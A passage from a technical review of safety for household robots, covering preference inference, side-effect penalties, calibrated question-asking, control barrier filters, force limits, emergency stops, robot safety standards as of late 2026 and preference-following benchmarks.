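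Suppose the designer tested a table-clearing robot in kitchens with bottles, mugs and plates, but no drawings. A reward function that gives +1 for binning a drawing and one that gives −100 would have produced identical behaviour in those kitchens. The robot should therefore treat both as possible, whichever one the designer wrote.

The formula is a version of the noisy-choice model in which the designer is the person choosing:

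P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, w is a set of weights the designer might really have wanted, and φ̃ is the average of the features that w̃ produced in the tests. Bayes' rule turns this into a range of plausible weights. The robot then picks the path ξ whose worst score across that range is highest:

ξ\* = argmax<sub>ξ</sub> min<sub>w</sub> w · φ(ξ)

For the drawing, the worst plausible score for binning is −100, so the robot leaves it alone.

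The robot needs more than the reward function to do this inference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists other things it must know in advance, including the alternatives the designer could have written and how the robot plans. A manufacturer could supply both, along with a record of its test kitchens.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world. The designer's map had only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of the map the robot later faced was lava. A robot that took its reward function literally would drive through the lava if that was the shortest way. A robot that planned for the worst case reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each kind of ground. Both did worse when a classifier that had never seen lava labelled the ground first, because the classifier could label lava as a target. A home robot would have similar trouble if its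 vision system had already labelled the drawing as waste paper.

The method has a known flaw: it avoids good things as well as bad ones. In the researchers' example, a robot steers clear of an unfamiliar pot of gold. The severity of the problem depends on the reference point. If leaving everything in place always scores zero, the robot will act only when every plausible set of weights gives the action a score above zero. If even one set in a hundred scores moving a mug below zero, the robot will leave it on the table, although under the calculation above it would move the mug at once. A robot that plans this way in a cluttered home may do almost nothing.

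*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the broader aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions. This aim also favours inaction when the current state is the reference point, because leaving the mug then scores the same under every function. In the grid world, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing each path with the robot's usual behaviour in the designer's tests, probably because a familiar route was usually still available. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would eventually matter most.

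### Penalties for side effects

An engineer can also discourage harm without knowing anything about preferences, by penalising change itself:

score = task reward − λ × ‖f(s) − f(s<sub>0</sub>)‖

The last term measures how far the features of the home, f(s), have changed from their starting values, and λ sets its weight. A more refined version, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty for moving a vase is then small, because the robot can move it back, but the penalty for breaking it is large.

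*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) compared both penalties in small grid worlds. Each stopped a robot from walking through a vase on its way to a door. When the room also contained a moving toy train, the robot with the simple penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. Relative reachability prevented this. But neither robot would put a fresh battery in the train unless its instructions mentioned the train, since using up a battery counts as a side effect.

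Clearing a table consists almost entirely of making changes. If moving a mug is worth 1 and counts as one unit of change, a robot with λ above 1 will leave every mug where it is. A robot with λ at 0.01 will clear the table, but the penalty will hardly discourage it from binning the drawing. Relative reachability doesn't solve this, because the household can't recover a flyer or a drawing after the rubbish collection. Shah and colleagues point out that such penalties discourage every irreversible effect, including the ones people want. They would discourage a robot from frying an egg, for example.

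### Reading preferences from how the home is arranged

Shah and colleagues' alternative was to work out which changes people mind. By the time a robot arrives, residents have been arranging the home for years, so its current state is evidence of what they care about. The robot considers each possible set of preferences θ and asks how likely the home would be to look as it does now:

p(s<sub>0</sub> | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

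The sum covers every past sequence of events τ that would have ended in the present state s<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose a vase stands in a hallway, and residents who didn't care about it would break it in 5% of weeks, while residents who did care never would. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that the residents care, one week with the vase intact raises that belief to only 51%. A year with it intact raises the belief to about 94%. By the same reasoning, a mug that has been on the piano since Tuesday is only weak evidence that the residents want it there.

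In the grid worlds, a robot using this method walked around the vase and the train and delivered the battery. It also harvested apples without any instruction, because it inferred the task from two apples in a basket beside the trees. This could be useful in a home, but the researchers note that the robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

In the known failure, a vase stood nowhere near the person's usual route. Someone who didn't care about the vase would also have left it intact, so the robot had no evidence that it mattered and broke it. A home has many such objects, like the wedding china at the back of a cupboard. In the test, the robot avoided the vase once the researchers made the robot uncertain about where the person had started, because some of the possible routes then went past the vase. This fix worked in a small grid but might not work in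 a house where nobody has opened the cupboard for a decade.

The robot also has to assume how long people have been acting on the home. When it assumed too long a period, it still learned what not to do, but it got worse at inferring tasks such as the apple harvest. The method is therefore safest for finding things a robot should leave alone.

The original method needed hand-written features and a complete model of the world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this with trained networks that simulate people's actions backwards in time. The system could reproduce a simulated robot's movement skill from a single snapshot of it, a much simpler task than inferring a household's preferences from the state of its kitchen.

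### Calibrating when to ask

The calculation at the start of this section depends on p, and large language models tend to be overconfident. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to correct for this, called KnowNo. A language model proposes up to four next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

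The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The developers collect example situations, label the right option in each, and record the model's confidence in that option. For 400 examples and a target of 85%, the basic method ranks these confidence scores from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the model later gives 0.45 to putting a thermos in the dishwasher, 0.35 to the work bag and 0.05 to the bin, the first two options meet the threshold, so the robot asks, "Dishwasher or work bag?"

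The right option is guaranteed to pass the threshold in at least 85% of new situations, however badly calibrated the model is. A worse model makes the robot ask more questions. The guarantee holds only if the new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the person answers truthfully, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

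In the first physical test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but not sweets. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it needed help in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot asked for help in 67% of trials and chose an acceptable plan in 87%, but completed only 76%, partly because its movements sometimes failed.

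KnowNo also controls how often the robot is wrong, but not how serious its errors are. A robot that meets an 85% target may make all its errors on thermoses. In the earlier example, binning a thermos without asking makes sense only if the robot is wrong less than 0.2% of the time. The basic method needs at least 499 labelled examples to support that error rate. With fewer, it has to keep every option, so the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps. They suggest a robot could collect examples from its user at home, but few families would accept that.

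*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any action it chooses. The system samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction. If one outcome passes the threshold, the robot acts. If several pass, it asks for clarification. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a person to take control and learns from what they do.

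The researchers also made the model less overconfident. When told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", the model tended to assume the user was right-handed if all the sampled movements went right. Their system therefore has the model first list possible intentions, including those of a left-handed user, and then evaluate the movements under each.

When a real robot arm sorted cups into clean and dirty bins, people had to help for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when people watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked a person to take over whenever several trained policies disagreed. These figures count a question as one step of help, which is an assumption about how much questions bother people. The guarantee still holds only if new situations resemble the examples, and the developers have to recalibrate the system whenever the robot learns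 something.

### Training models to ask

A threshold applies only to options the model has already generated. Someone making breakfast may want oat milk, nuts on the yogurt and the coffee served first, but the robot won't ask about nuts if its model hasn't generated that option. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this kind of open-ended asking. It has eight breakfast tasks and 16 imaginary users with about 14 preferences each, of which five or six apply to a typical task. The kitchen exists only as text, and a language model plays the user.

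The training method, Reflection-DPO, uses two copies of a language model, a teacher that can see the user's preferences and a student that can't. When the teacher would act differently from the student, such as by adding almonds to the cereal, the student proposes a question that might have revealed the reason. The system tests whether an answer would make the teacher's action more likely. If so, it trains the student to ask that question instead of taking its planned action. The table shows results for users who were not in the training data.

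| Model | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, may ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Asking clearly helps, but each question achieves little. Asking 9.5 questions satisfied roughly 0.8 more preferences per breakfast than never asking, or about 0.08 per question. If turning a violated preference into a satisfied one is worth 2 (a gain of 1 and an avoided loss of 1), each question gains about 0.17, less than the 0.2 deducted per question in the earlier example. Reflection-DPO's training did not penalise questions, so it gave no incentive to ask fewer. The teacher's score also shows that preferences were only part of the problem. The teacher sometimes fetched the butter and toasted the bread but did not butter the toast.

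He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, added a price for asking. They trained a simulated household robot to choose between asking and acting over several days, with a limited budget of questions and a memory of earlier answers. Their measure of success is

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks questions and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 on U. A robot that asks at every other step has to be right 90% of the time to get the same score. In tests with simulated people whose routines it did not know at first, the trained robot scored higher than robots that never asked, on both accuracy and U. But U gives every error the same weight, and once the robot has used up its budget for questions, it acts on its best guess. If it is still unsure whether to put a thermos in the bin, it should leave the thermos where it is.

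### Choosing from a few tested policies

All of these methods can give each robot a different policy, which makes testing difficult. To be 95% confident that a policy fails dangerously in fewer than one task in 1,000, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials without such a failure. Testing five policies this way would take about 15,000 trials, but testing a separate policy for each of 10,000 households would take about 30 million.

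*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC. Many users each label some short recordings of robot behaviour as good or bad. The system learns a small number of reward functions from these labels, and the manufacturer decides how many. It then trains one policy for each reward function, and the manufacturer can test these policies before any robot reaches a home.

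The system first trains a shared network on the recordings alone, so that mistakes in the labels can't distort how it represents the robot's movements. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward function that best predicts their labels and retraining each function on its own users' labels. Other users' labels count for 5% as much, which stops a function with only a few users from fitting mistakes in those users' labels.

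The researchers tested PREC with 30 scripted users and four simulated walking or running robots. The users differed in how much they valued qualities such as speed, stability and energy efficiency. With 50 or 100 labels per user, PREC with three or five policies gave higher average satisfaction than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, and it also did better for the worst-off 30% of users. Separate policies did poorly because each had so few labels to learn from. In a further test on one of the robots, separate policies gave higher average satisfaction than PREC once each user had given 500 labels.

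PREC can serve people with unusual preferences much worse than its average scores suggest. On a four-legged robot, average satisfaction across the versions of PREC was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 for the worst-off 30%. That lower figure is itself an average over nine of the 30 users, so one household could have fared much worse. If two homes in 30 never want a thermos in the dishwasher, PREC may divide users by some more common disagreement and give both homes a policy that puts it there.

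Tested policies are still a reasonable starting point for a home robot, especially for how it moves near people, where an untested policy could injure someone. But the robot could store where the thermos goes as a setting for each household, as long as the manufacturer tested the policy with every kind of place a resident might choose. Kim and colleagues have not yet tried PREC with real people's preferences or a physical robot.

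### What caution costs the user

One objection is that caution only moves the work from the robot to the resident. Answering 22 questions about breakfast could take as much effort as making it, and if the robot leaves things alone, the resident has to clear the table. Even PREC relies on users to label recordings, although 10 labels each were enough for it to beat separate policies in one simulated test.

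The objection is partly right, and researchers have little evidence on how large the burden is. The users in ADAPT, PACT and PREC were programs, which don't tire of questions. Ren and colleagues assumed that people would always help faithfully. Few real users have given an opinion, and some of those who did found Hu and colleagues' questions disruptive. The value of 0.2 for c is therefore a guess, and the true value probably rises with each question asked in a day.

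A bad question also does more harm than interrupting the resident. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that a question can be efficient in theory but hard to answer, which leads to wrong or unsure replies and then to more questions. Their system therefore weighs how easily a person could answer against how many objects the answer would rule out. Wrong answers matter a great deal when C is large. If the resident misunderstands 10% of questions about binning the thermos, the value of asking falls from 0.75 to about 0.16. At 15%, the value is negative, and the robot should leave the thermos alone.

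A robot can also avoid some questions by watching. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the demands, such as walking, lifting or remembering, of the tasks a person does alone with those of the tasks they hand to the robot. When a request is vague, the system scores each possible task by multiplying how well it fits the situation by how likely the person is to want help with it, then offers the few highest-scoring tasks for the person to choose from. The robot could wrongly conclude that someone likes carrying laundry upstairs when they have just never thought to ask for help.

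The best reply to the objection is that a robot can reuse an answer. At p = 0.95, moving the mug without asking loses an average of 0.05 each time through mistakes. If nobody corrects those mistakes, a question with a penalty of 0.2 is worth asking when the robot will use the answer more than four times. A robot should therefore ask about a daily habit in its first week, even when a mistake would be minor, but ask about a one-time event only if a mistake would be serious. ADAPT does not capture the benefit of reusing answers, because its robot starts each breakfast with no memory of the last one.

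## Physical limits that learning cannot change, and how they are tested

The methods described so far depend on a robot's estimates of what people want and how much a mistake would matter, and either estimate can be wrong. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, still makes 100 mistakes a day.

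Engineers add limits that hold even when the learned policy is wrong. A light, soft body makes collisions less harmful. The motor controllers cap force, speed and power, and stop the arm when it touches something unexpected. A safety filter, a separate program between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed movement and alters any that would break a limit.

### Light arms, low speeds and stopping on contact

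A simple spring model gives the peak force when an arm hits someone who can't move out of the way:

F = v × √(M × k)

Here v is the arm's speed, M is its moving mass, and k is the stiffness of the contact, which is the force needed to compress the padding and flesh by a given distance. The table gives examples in newtons (N). One newton is about the weight of 100 grams.

| Moving mass | Stiffness | Speed | Peak force |
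|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 25 N per mm | 0.4 m/s | 126 N |
| 4 kg | 5 N per mm (padded) | 0.4 m/s | 57 N |
| 2 kg | 5 N per mm (padded) | 0.4 m/s | 40 N |
| 2 kg | 5 N per mm (padded) | 0.1 m/s | 10 N |

Halving a robot arm's speed halves the force of a collision, while halving the mass or the stiffness reduces it by only 29%. But a light, padded arm still reduces the force if the software or sensors that enforce a speed limit fail.

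A robot can detect contact through sensors in its skin, or by noticing that its motors are working harder than the movement should require, and then stop or back away. This usually happens too late to reduce the force of the initial impact. For the 2 kg arm in the table, the force peaks about 31 milliseconds after contact, so a robot that needs 50 milliseconds to react does so after the peak. Stopping on contact helps more when the arm has pinned someone's hand against a tabletop, because it keeps the motors from pressing harder.

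A cap on motor force limits how hard the arm can press, even if the robot doesn't notice a person's hand. A cap on power limits the product of force and speed. For example, a 20-watt cap allows the arm to push with up to 100 N at 0.2 m/s, but only 20 N at 1 m/s.

Whether contact hurts also depends on its area. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) quotes limits for the onset of pain from ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's specification for industrial robots that work beside people. The limits are 120 N per square centimetre on the chest and 160 on the back or shoulder. By the paper's calculation, a robot pressing with 15 N over a quarter of a square centimetre exerts only 60 N per square centimetre. If the robot is holding a fork whose tines touch 0.04 square centimetres of skin, the same force produces 375 N per square centimetre. A home robot therefore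 needs a lower force limit, or a greater distance from people, when it is holding something sharp.

### How a safety filter slows the robot near people

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. Suppose a robot must stay at least a distance m from a person and is currently at distance d. The barrier function is then d − m, and the filter doesn't let it shrink faster than a fixed rate, a, times its current value. This gives a speed limit:

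approach speed ≤ a(d − m)

With a = 1 per second and m = 0.1 metres, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the person | Fastest allowed approach |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 50 cm | 0.4 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.1 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 |
| 5 cm | robot must back away at 0.05 m/s |

The robot slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the minimum distance. If it starts 50 cm away and always moves as fast as the rule allows, it will be 25 cm away after one second and 12 cm away after three.

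The filter selects the permitted movement closest to the one the policy outputs. Suppose the robot is carrying a plate past a resident 20 cm away, and the policy outputs a velocity of 0.4 m/s sideways and 0.3 m/s towards the resident. The filter cuts the speed towards the resident to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works or what it has learned, so the filter can stay the same while a household keeps correcting the robot or when the manufacturer replaces the policy.

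### What the guarantee assumes

A barrier function guarantees the minimum distance only if the robot locates people accurately. If its camera overestimates distances by 10 cm, a robot with a 10 cm minimum will stop only when it touches the person. If a counter hides a crawling baby from the camera, the filter will allow full speed.

The guarantee also has to account for people's movement, because d shrinks when either the person or the robot approaches the other. If a resident half a metre away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the formula requires the robot to retreat at 0.6 m/s. A robot with its back to a kitchen counter can't do that, so it can only stop and rely on its padding. Nguyen and colleagues describe filters that predict where a person's hand will go and keep a larger margin when the prediction is uncertain. This is less restrictive than always assuming the worst case, but the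 prediction can be wrong.

The filter also relies on the robot moving as commanded. To follow the speed limit while approaching someone who is standing still, the robot has to decelerate at its speed multiplied by a. At half a metre with a = 1, that is 0.4 m/s², gentle enough for carrying a mug of coffee. With a = 10, the robot could approach at 4 m/s but would have to brake at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. A heavy pan or a worn motor can leave the robot unable to brake as hard as the filter requires.

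Limits can also conflict, as when an arm reaching into a cabinet has no movement that keeps every joint far enough from every surface. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that relaxes the limits in such cases while keeping the violations as small as possible. That is sensible when the risk is a scratched cabinet door, but a home robot should never relax a limit that protects a person to avoid damaging furniture.

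Some filters learn their own boundaries. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that learns the boundary from examples of safe and unsafe situations, and they favour updating it as the robot's body and surroundings change. A run of misleading examples could teach the robot that 2 cm from a face is safe. A manufacturer could avoid this by letting learning widen the margins but never reduce them below a factory minimum.

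A minimum distance also doesn't work when the task requires contact, such as steadying someone as they stand up. The robot must then switch from a distance limit to a force limit, and a program outside the learned policy should control the switch. Otherwise, a policy that wrongly predicts that someone wants a hug could turn off the distance limit.

### Rules about particular objects

A filter based only on distance treats a full cup the same as an empty one. To follow a rule such as "no water over a laptop", the robot has to recognise both the laptop and the water in the cup. An engineer can then reuse the formula above, with d as the horizontal distance between the cup and the edge of the laptop, and add a limit on how far the cup may tilt. With this rule, the owner from the earlier studies would not have had to push the arm away from the laptop.

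The weak point of these limits is that they depend on the robot recognizing objects. If its vision system misses a laptop on 1% of trips and the robot passes it 20 times a day, the laptop will be unprotected about once every five days. The robot can reduce this risk by treating anything that might be a laptop as one, since a short detour adds little time.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) provides some evidence that rare hazards are hard to recognise. Tayal and Nambi used vision-language models to score camera images from simulated homes for hazards such as fragile objects, dangerous equipment and blind spots. Models with fewer than eight billion parameters scored unusual scenes unreliably, even after the researchers added questions designed to catch those scenes. An object-aware rule would be most useful in such scenes, because engineers are least likely to have planned for them.

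### Training a policy to respect limits

Another approach is to train the policy itself to avoid harm. Much of this work concerns vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour and then trained the model under a constraint: it should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average total cost of its violations within a budget. In practice, the training maximises

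reward − λ × cost

and raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds the budget. Paper Notes' *SafeVLA* gives the results for tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects. The cost of violations fell by about 84%, and task success rose by 3.85%.

But the constraint applies only to the average. A robot allowed an average of 1 unit of damage per task could complete 99 tasks perfectly, cause 100 units of damage on the next, and still meet the constraint. *VLSA* (2025) similarly objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. It proposes adding a layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot runs.

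Tayal and Nambi kept safety in the training but changed how it works. They trained a second network to estimate a safety value for each situation:

V = max over ways of acting (min over future moments of the safety margin)

The margin is positive while the robot is safe and negative during a violation. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as well as possible from now on. A robot moving at full speed 5 cm from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but V is already negative if it can't stop in time. When the second network estimates that the robot can stay safe, the policy trains only on task reward, and otherwise it trains only on getting back to safety. The aim is to make the robot cautious only near danger.

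They tested this in five simulated environments, with 200 attempts each. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the task without any violations. The table shows two of the tests. In one, a wheeled robot had to fetch objects in simulated homes, and in the other, an arm had to reach a target on a table without touching a cylinder. The filter in the third row uses barrier functions learned from camera images.

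| Method | Fetching: success | Fetching: violation cost | Reaching: success | Reaching: violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 15% | 14.1 | 10% | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 34% | 9.0 | 34% | 13.4 |
| Camera-based filter | 18% | 6.3 | 29% | 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 49% | 5.5 | 45% | 3.5 |

ShieldVLA's violation cost was 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's across the five environments. Even so, the best method failed about half the time on both tasks in the table, and violations remained too common for any of these policies to be used alone near a child.

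The tests also show that greater caution can make a robot less successful at its task. In the reaching task, the researchers trained the second network only on whether a collision had happened, without the detailed hazard scores. The violation cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but success fell from 45% to 25%. They suggest that the network became too quick to treat situations as unsafe, which kept the robot from proceeding with the task.

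Ordinary changes in a room can undo some of the training. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in a navigation test, SafeVLA's violation cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. In a separate test in simulated homes, ShieldVLA's cost fell under the same kinds of change. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tried ShieldVLA on a physical robot.

All of this training depends on the robot making unsafe movements somewhere. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that physical trials are expensive and that an unsafe one has physical consequences, unlike a chatbot's bad answer. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trials into a learned video model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each action and how likely a collision would be. The policy can then try unsafe actions without damaging anything. But if the video model's training data doesn't show how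 a full mug tips, the policy won't learn to prevent it.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a humanoid that climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a separate filter after being trained with a barrier function. That shows the training can work well, but it isn't a good reason to leave the filter out. The training is also useful in a robot with a filter, because the filter will interrupt the task less often if the policy rarely breaks the limits.

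### Policies that take a force limit as an input

Lu and colleagues built a policy for a humanoid that has to touch people, for example to hug them or help them stand up. The policy treats each shoulder, elbow and hand as if a spring were pulling it towards its target position. An ordinary spring pulls harder the farther it is from the target, so a person standing in the way would feel a growing force. The researchers therefore scaled the spring's force down whenever it exceeded a limit τ:

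F<sub>limited</sub> = F × min(1, τ / |F|)

Suppose the target position for the robot's hand is 20 cm too far forward because the person is larger than expected, and the spring pulls with 100 N per metre. The force would be 20 N, but with the force limit τ set to 10 N, the formula reduces it to 10 N. During training, τ varied between 5 and 15 N and the policy received its current value as an input, so the user can change the limit without retraining the robot.

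In one test on a real robot, the researchers pushed its wrist with a force gauge. With the force limit set to 10 N, the arm gave way at around 10 N, within a range of 5 to 15 N, in several postures. With two policies trained without such a limit, the arm resisted until the push reached 24.6 N and 51.1 N. The robot also hugged a mannequin wearing pressure sensors, and the forces stayed moderate whether or not the researchers had moved the mannequin out of position. With the limit at 5 N, the robot could hold a balloon. With the other two policies, the robot kept squeezing until it lost its balance and dropped the balloon.

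The physical robot sometimes exceeded its force limit, τ, by 1 to 3 N. That excess is unlikely to hurt anyone in a hug, but it means that τ is a target the policy has learned to meet rather than a hard limit. Training penalised force only when it was more than 10 N above τ, so that the policy wouldn't become too cautious. The limit also applies to each point separately, so a hug with both arms could press with several times τ in total.

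The researchers don't report how often the robot exceeded its limit, and a count from real use would be more informative than the size of the excess. They note that the springs in their simulation don't reproduce friction or the way human tissue deforms.

A force limit that users can adjust is partly a preference, since one person may like a firm hug and another a light one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that getting the preference wrong then becomes a safety problem. The robot could learn the preferred force from corrections, but only below a fixed maximum set in the motor controllers. Corrections can be ambiguous, since someone who keeps pulling the robot closer may want a firmer hug or may be losing their balance.

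### When cutting the power is dangerous

The usual emergency stop cuts power to the motors. This works for a robot vacuum, which stops where it is, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright.

If a 30 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass falls 0.8 metres, it releases

30 kg × 9.81 m/s<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 m ≈ 235 joules

That is as much energy as a 10 kg sack has after falling 2.4 metres. The 2 kg arm in the first table, moving at 0.4 m/s, has only 0.16 joules. Limits on the arm's force and speed therefore give almost no protection from the robot's largest physical hazard. A resident who presses the emergency stop while standing beside the robot could cause it to fall on them.

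A safer stop would have the robot move away from people, crouch or sit down, and only then switch off its motors. But this requires working motors, sensors and control software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason somebody pressed the button. The manufacturer would need to add a backup power supply and a simple, separately tested controller for sitting down. A base with wheels and a low centre of mass avoids most of the problem but cannot climb stairs.

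Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, a system for falls that the robot can no longer prevent. A small network runs beside the main controller and predicts falls. When a fall becomes unavoidable, a second policy takes over, delays the impact and spreads the force over sturdier parts of the body. Researchers tested it on a full-size humanoid by pulling the robot over with a rope at 3 m/s. However, the system protects the robot, and a robot that falls in a way that spares its head and hands could still land with its whole weight on a toddler.

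Good balance makes falls rarer, but short demonstrations can't show that falls are rare enough. In another study that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a humanoid crossed a 20 cm wide beam twenty times without failing. At 95% confidence, twenty successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

A robot holding part of someone's body has a similar problem even if it can't fall over. Suppose it is supporting a resident's arm, which might weigh 4 kg, and the power fails. If its joints go limp, the resident's arm drops, possibly with the robot's on top of it. If brakes lock the joints, the resident may not be able to get free. The robot should instead keep supporting the arm gently, give way if the resident pulls, and lower it slowly onto the bed. The right way to stop depends on what the robot is doing, so if a resident is leaning on it to stand up, it should hold its position for a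 few seconds longer.

### Standards and law in December 2026

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots in homes. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a revision will extend to service robots for personal and professional use. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision covers the conditions under which robots and people touch, and excludes industrial and medical uses. The final draft has been in the approval stage since July 2025, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* from ISS, the Serbian standards body. ISO had not published it by September 2026, when Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide to the rules.

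A manufacturer can find numerical contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, which ISO moved into its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in the 2025 edition. Both documents concern workplaces, and a limit suited to a factory worker may be too high for a baby or someone with fragile bones.

ISO is also drafting the first standard specifically for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, because it found that existing industrial standards didn't address their hazards. The standard was still a committee draft in mid-2026, an earlier stage than the ISO 13482 revision. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines these machines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover humanoids in homes, and it refers makers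 of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482.

Draft standards also leave a gap for people who need physical help. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* describes a draft revision of ISO 13482 that sets no requirements for robots that transport people. ISO says its separate draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots also leaves out lifting or transporting people.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique reports that changes to the timetable of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, do not delay this date. Manufacturers often show that they comply with such laws by following a harmonised standard, a standard the EU has officially cited for that purpose. No harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of walking humanoids, so their manufacturers will have to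 make more of the safety case themselves, and the quality of their arguments may vary.

The regulation covers machines whose behaviour changes after sale. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards from changes they intend and can foresee when they put the machine on the market. The control system must keep a machine that changes its own behaviour within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These requirements suit a robot that learns preferences inside a fixed safety filter, but they are harder to apply to a general household robot because a resident may teach it a chore that the manufacturer never defined.

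Technical standards have not caught up with this kind of learning, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that they still assume a machine with fixed, certified behaviour. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters for physical limits too, because an intruder who can rewrite the filter can remove those limits.

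China is planning a much larger set of standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft plan to write the standards by 2028, on subjects including testing, safety governance and ethics. The plan was open for public comment until 23 September 2026.

### What a gentle robot can still get wrong

None of these limits would stop a robot from gently putting a thermos in the bin, so protecting belongings still depends on the robot asking before it throws things away.

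Mistakes about food can be more serious. Suppose Aunt Barbara has coeliac disease, and other people at the table put ordinary bread beside her plate five times because that spot is easiest to reach. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 2, those five moves would raise the robot's estimated probability that the bread belongs there from 0.5 to 0.94. The robot could then make Barbara ill by serving her the bread, even if it didn't touch anyone or spill anything.

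The household should therefore enter a medical restriction like Barbara's as a safety constraint, and the robot should store it where corrections can't change it. Removing it should require a deliberate step, such as confirmation from Barbara. The robot will also need information its camera can't provide, because flour in a sauce is invisible and a knife may carry crumbs from the last loaf. If the robot can't establish what is in a dish, it should leave serving Barbara to someone who can.

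## Simulations and laboratory studies of people teaching robots

In a simulation, a robot can serve Aunt Barbara ordinary bread, which she can't eat, without making anyone ill. Researchers can also tell whether the robot failed because it lacked the skill or because it ignored what the user wanted.

### How well current policies follow stated preferences

Li and colleagues designed LIBERO-PeRM to distinguish these two failures. Its 312 tasks form five suites, which cover single preferences, the effect of more training data, conflicts, combinations, and preferences that users only hint at. The tasks use 37 preferences of three types. Motion preferences concern the robot's path, such as staying away from the stove. Skill preferences concern how the robot does one step, such as picking up a mug by the handle. User profiles affect which object or place it chooses, as in the earlier example of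 the coaster.

Each attempt gets a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it meets the preference, and a failed task always scores 0. The researchers first added preferences to the instructions for six vision-language-action models that had not been trained on those preferences. The best model, π0.5 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, completed 97.6% of the tasks when the instruction contained no preference. The table shows its results with preferences before and after training on demonstrations of them.

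| Type of preference | Untrained: task completed | Untrained: satisfaction | Trained, familiar layout: satisfaction | Trained, new layout: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

For motion and skill preferences, the untrained model nearly always finished the task but mostly ignored how the user wanted it done. It rarely finished tasks that came with a user profile, because the profile changes which object or place is right.

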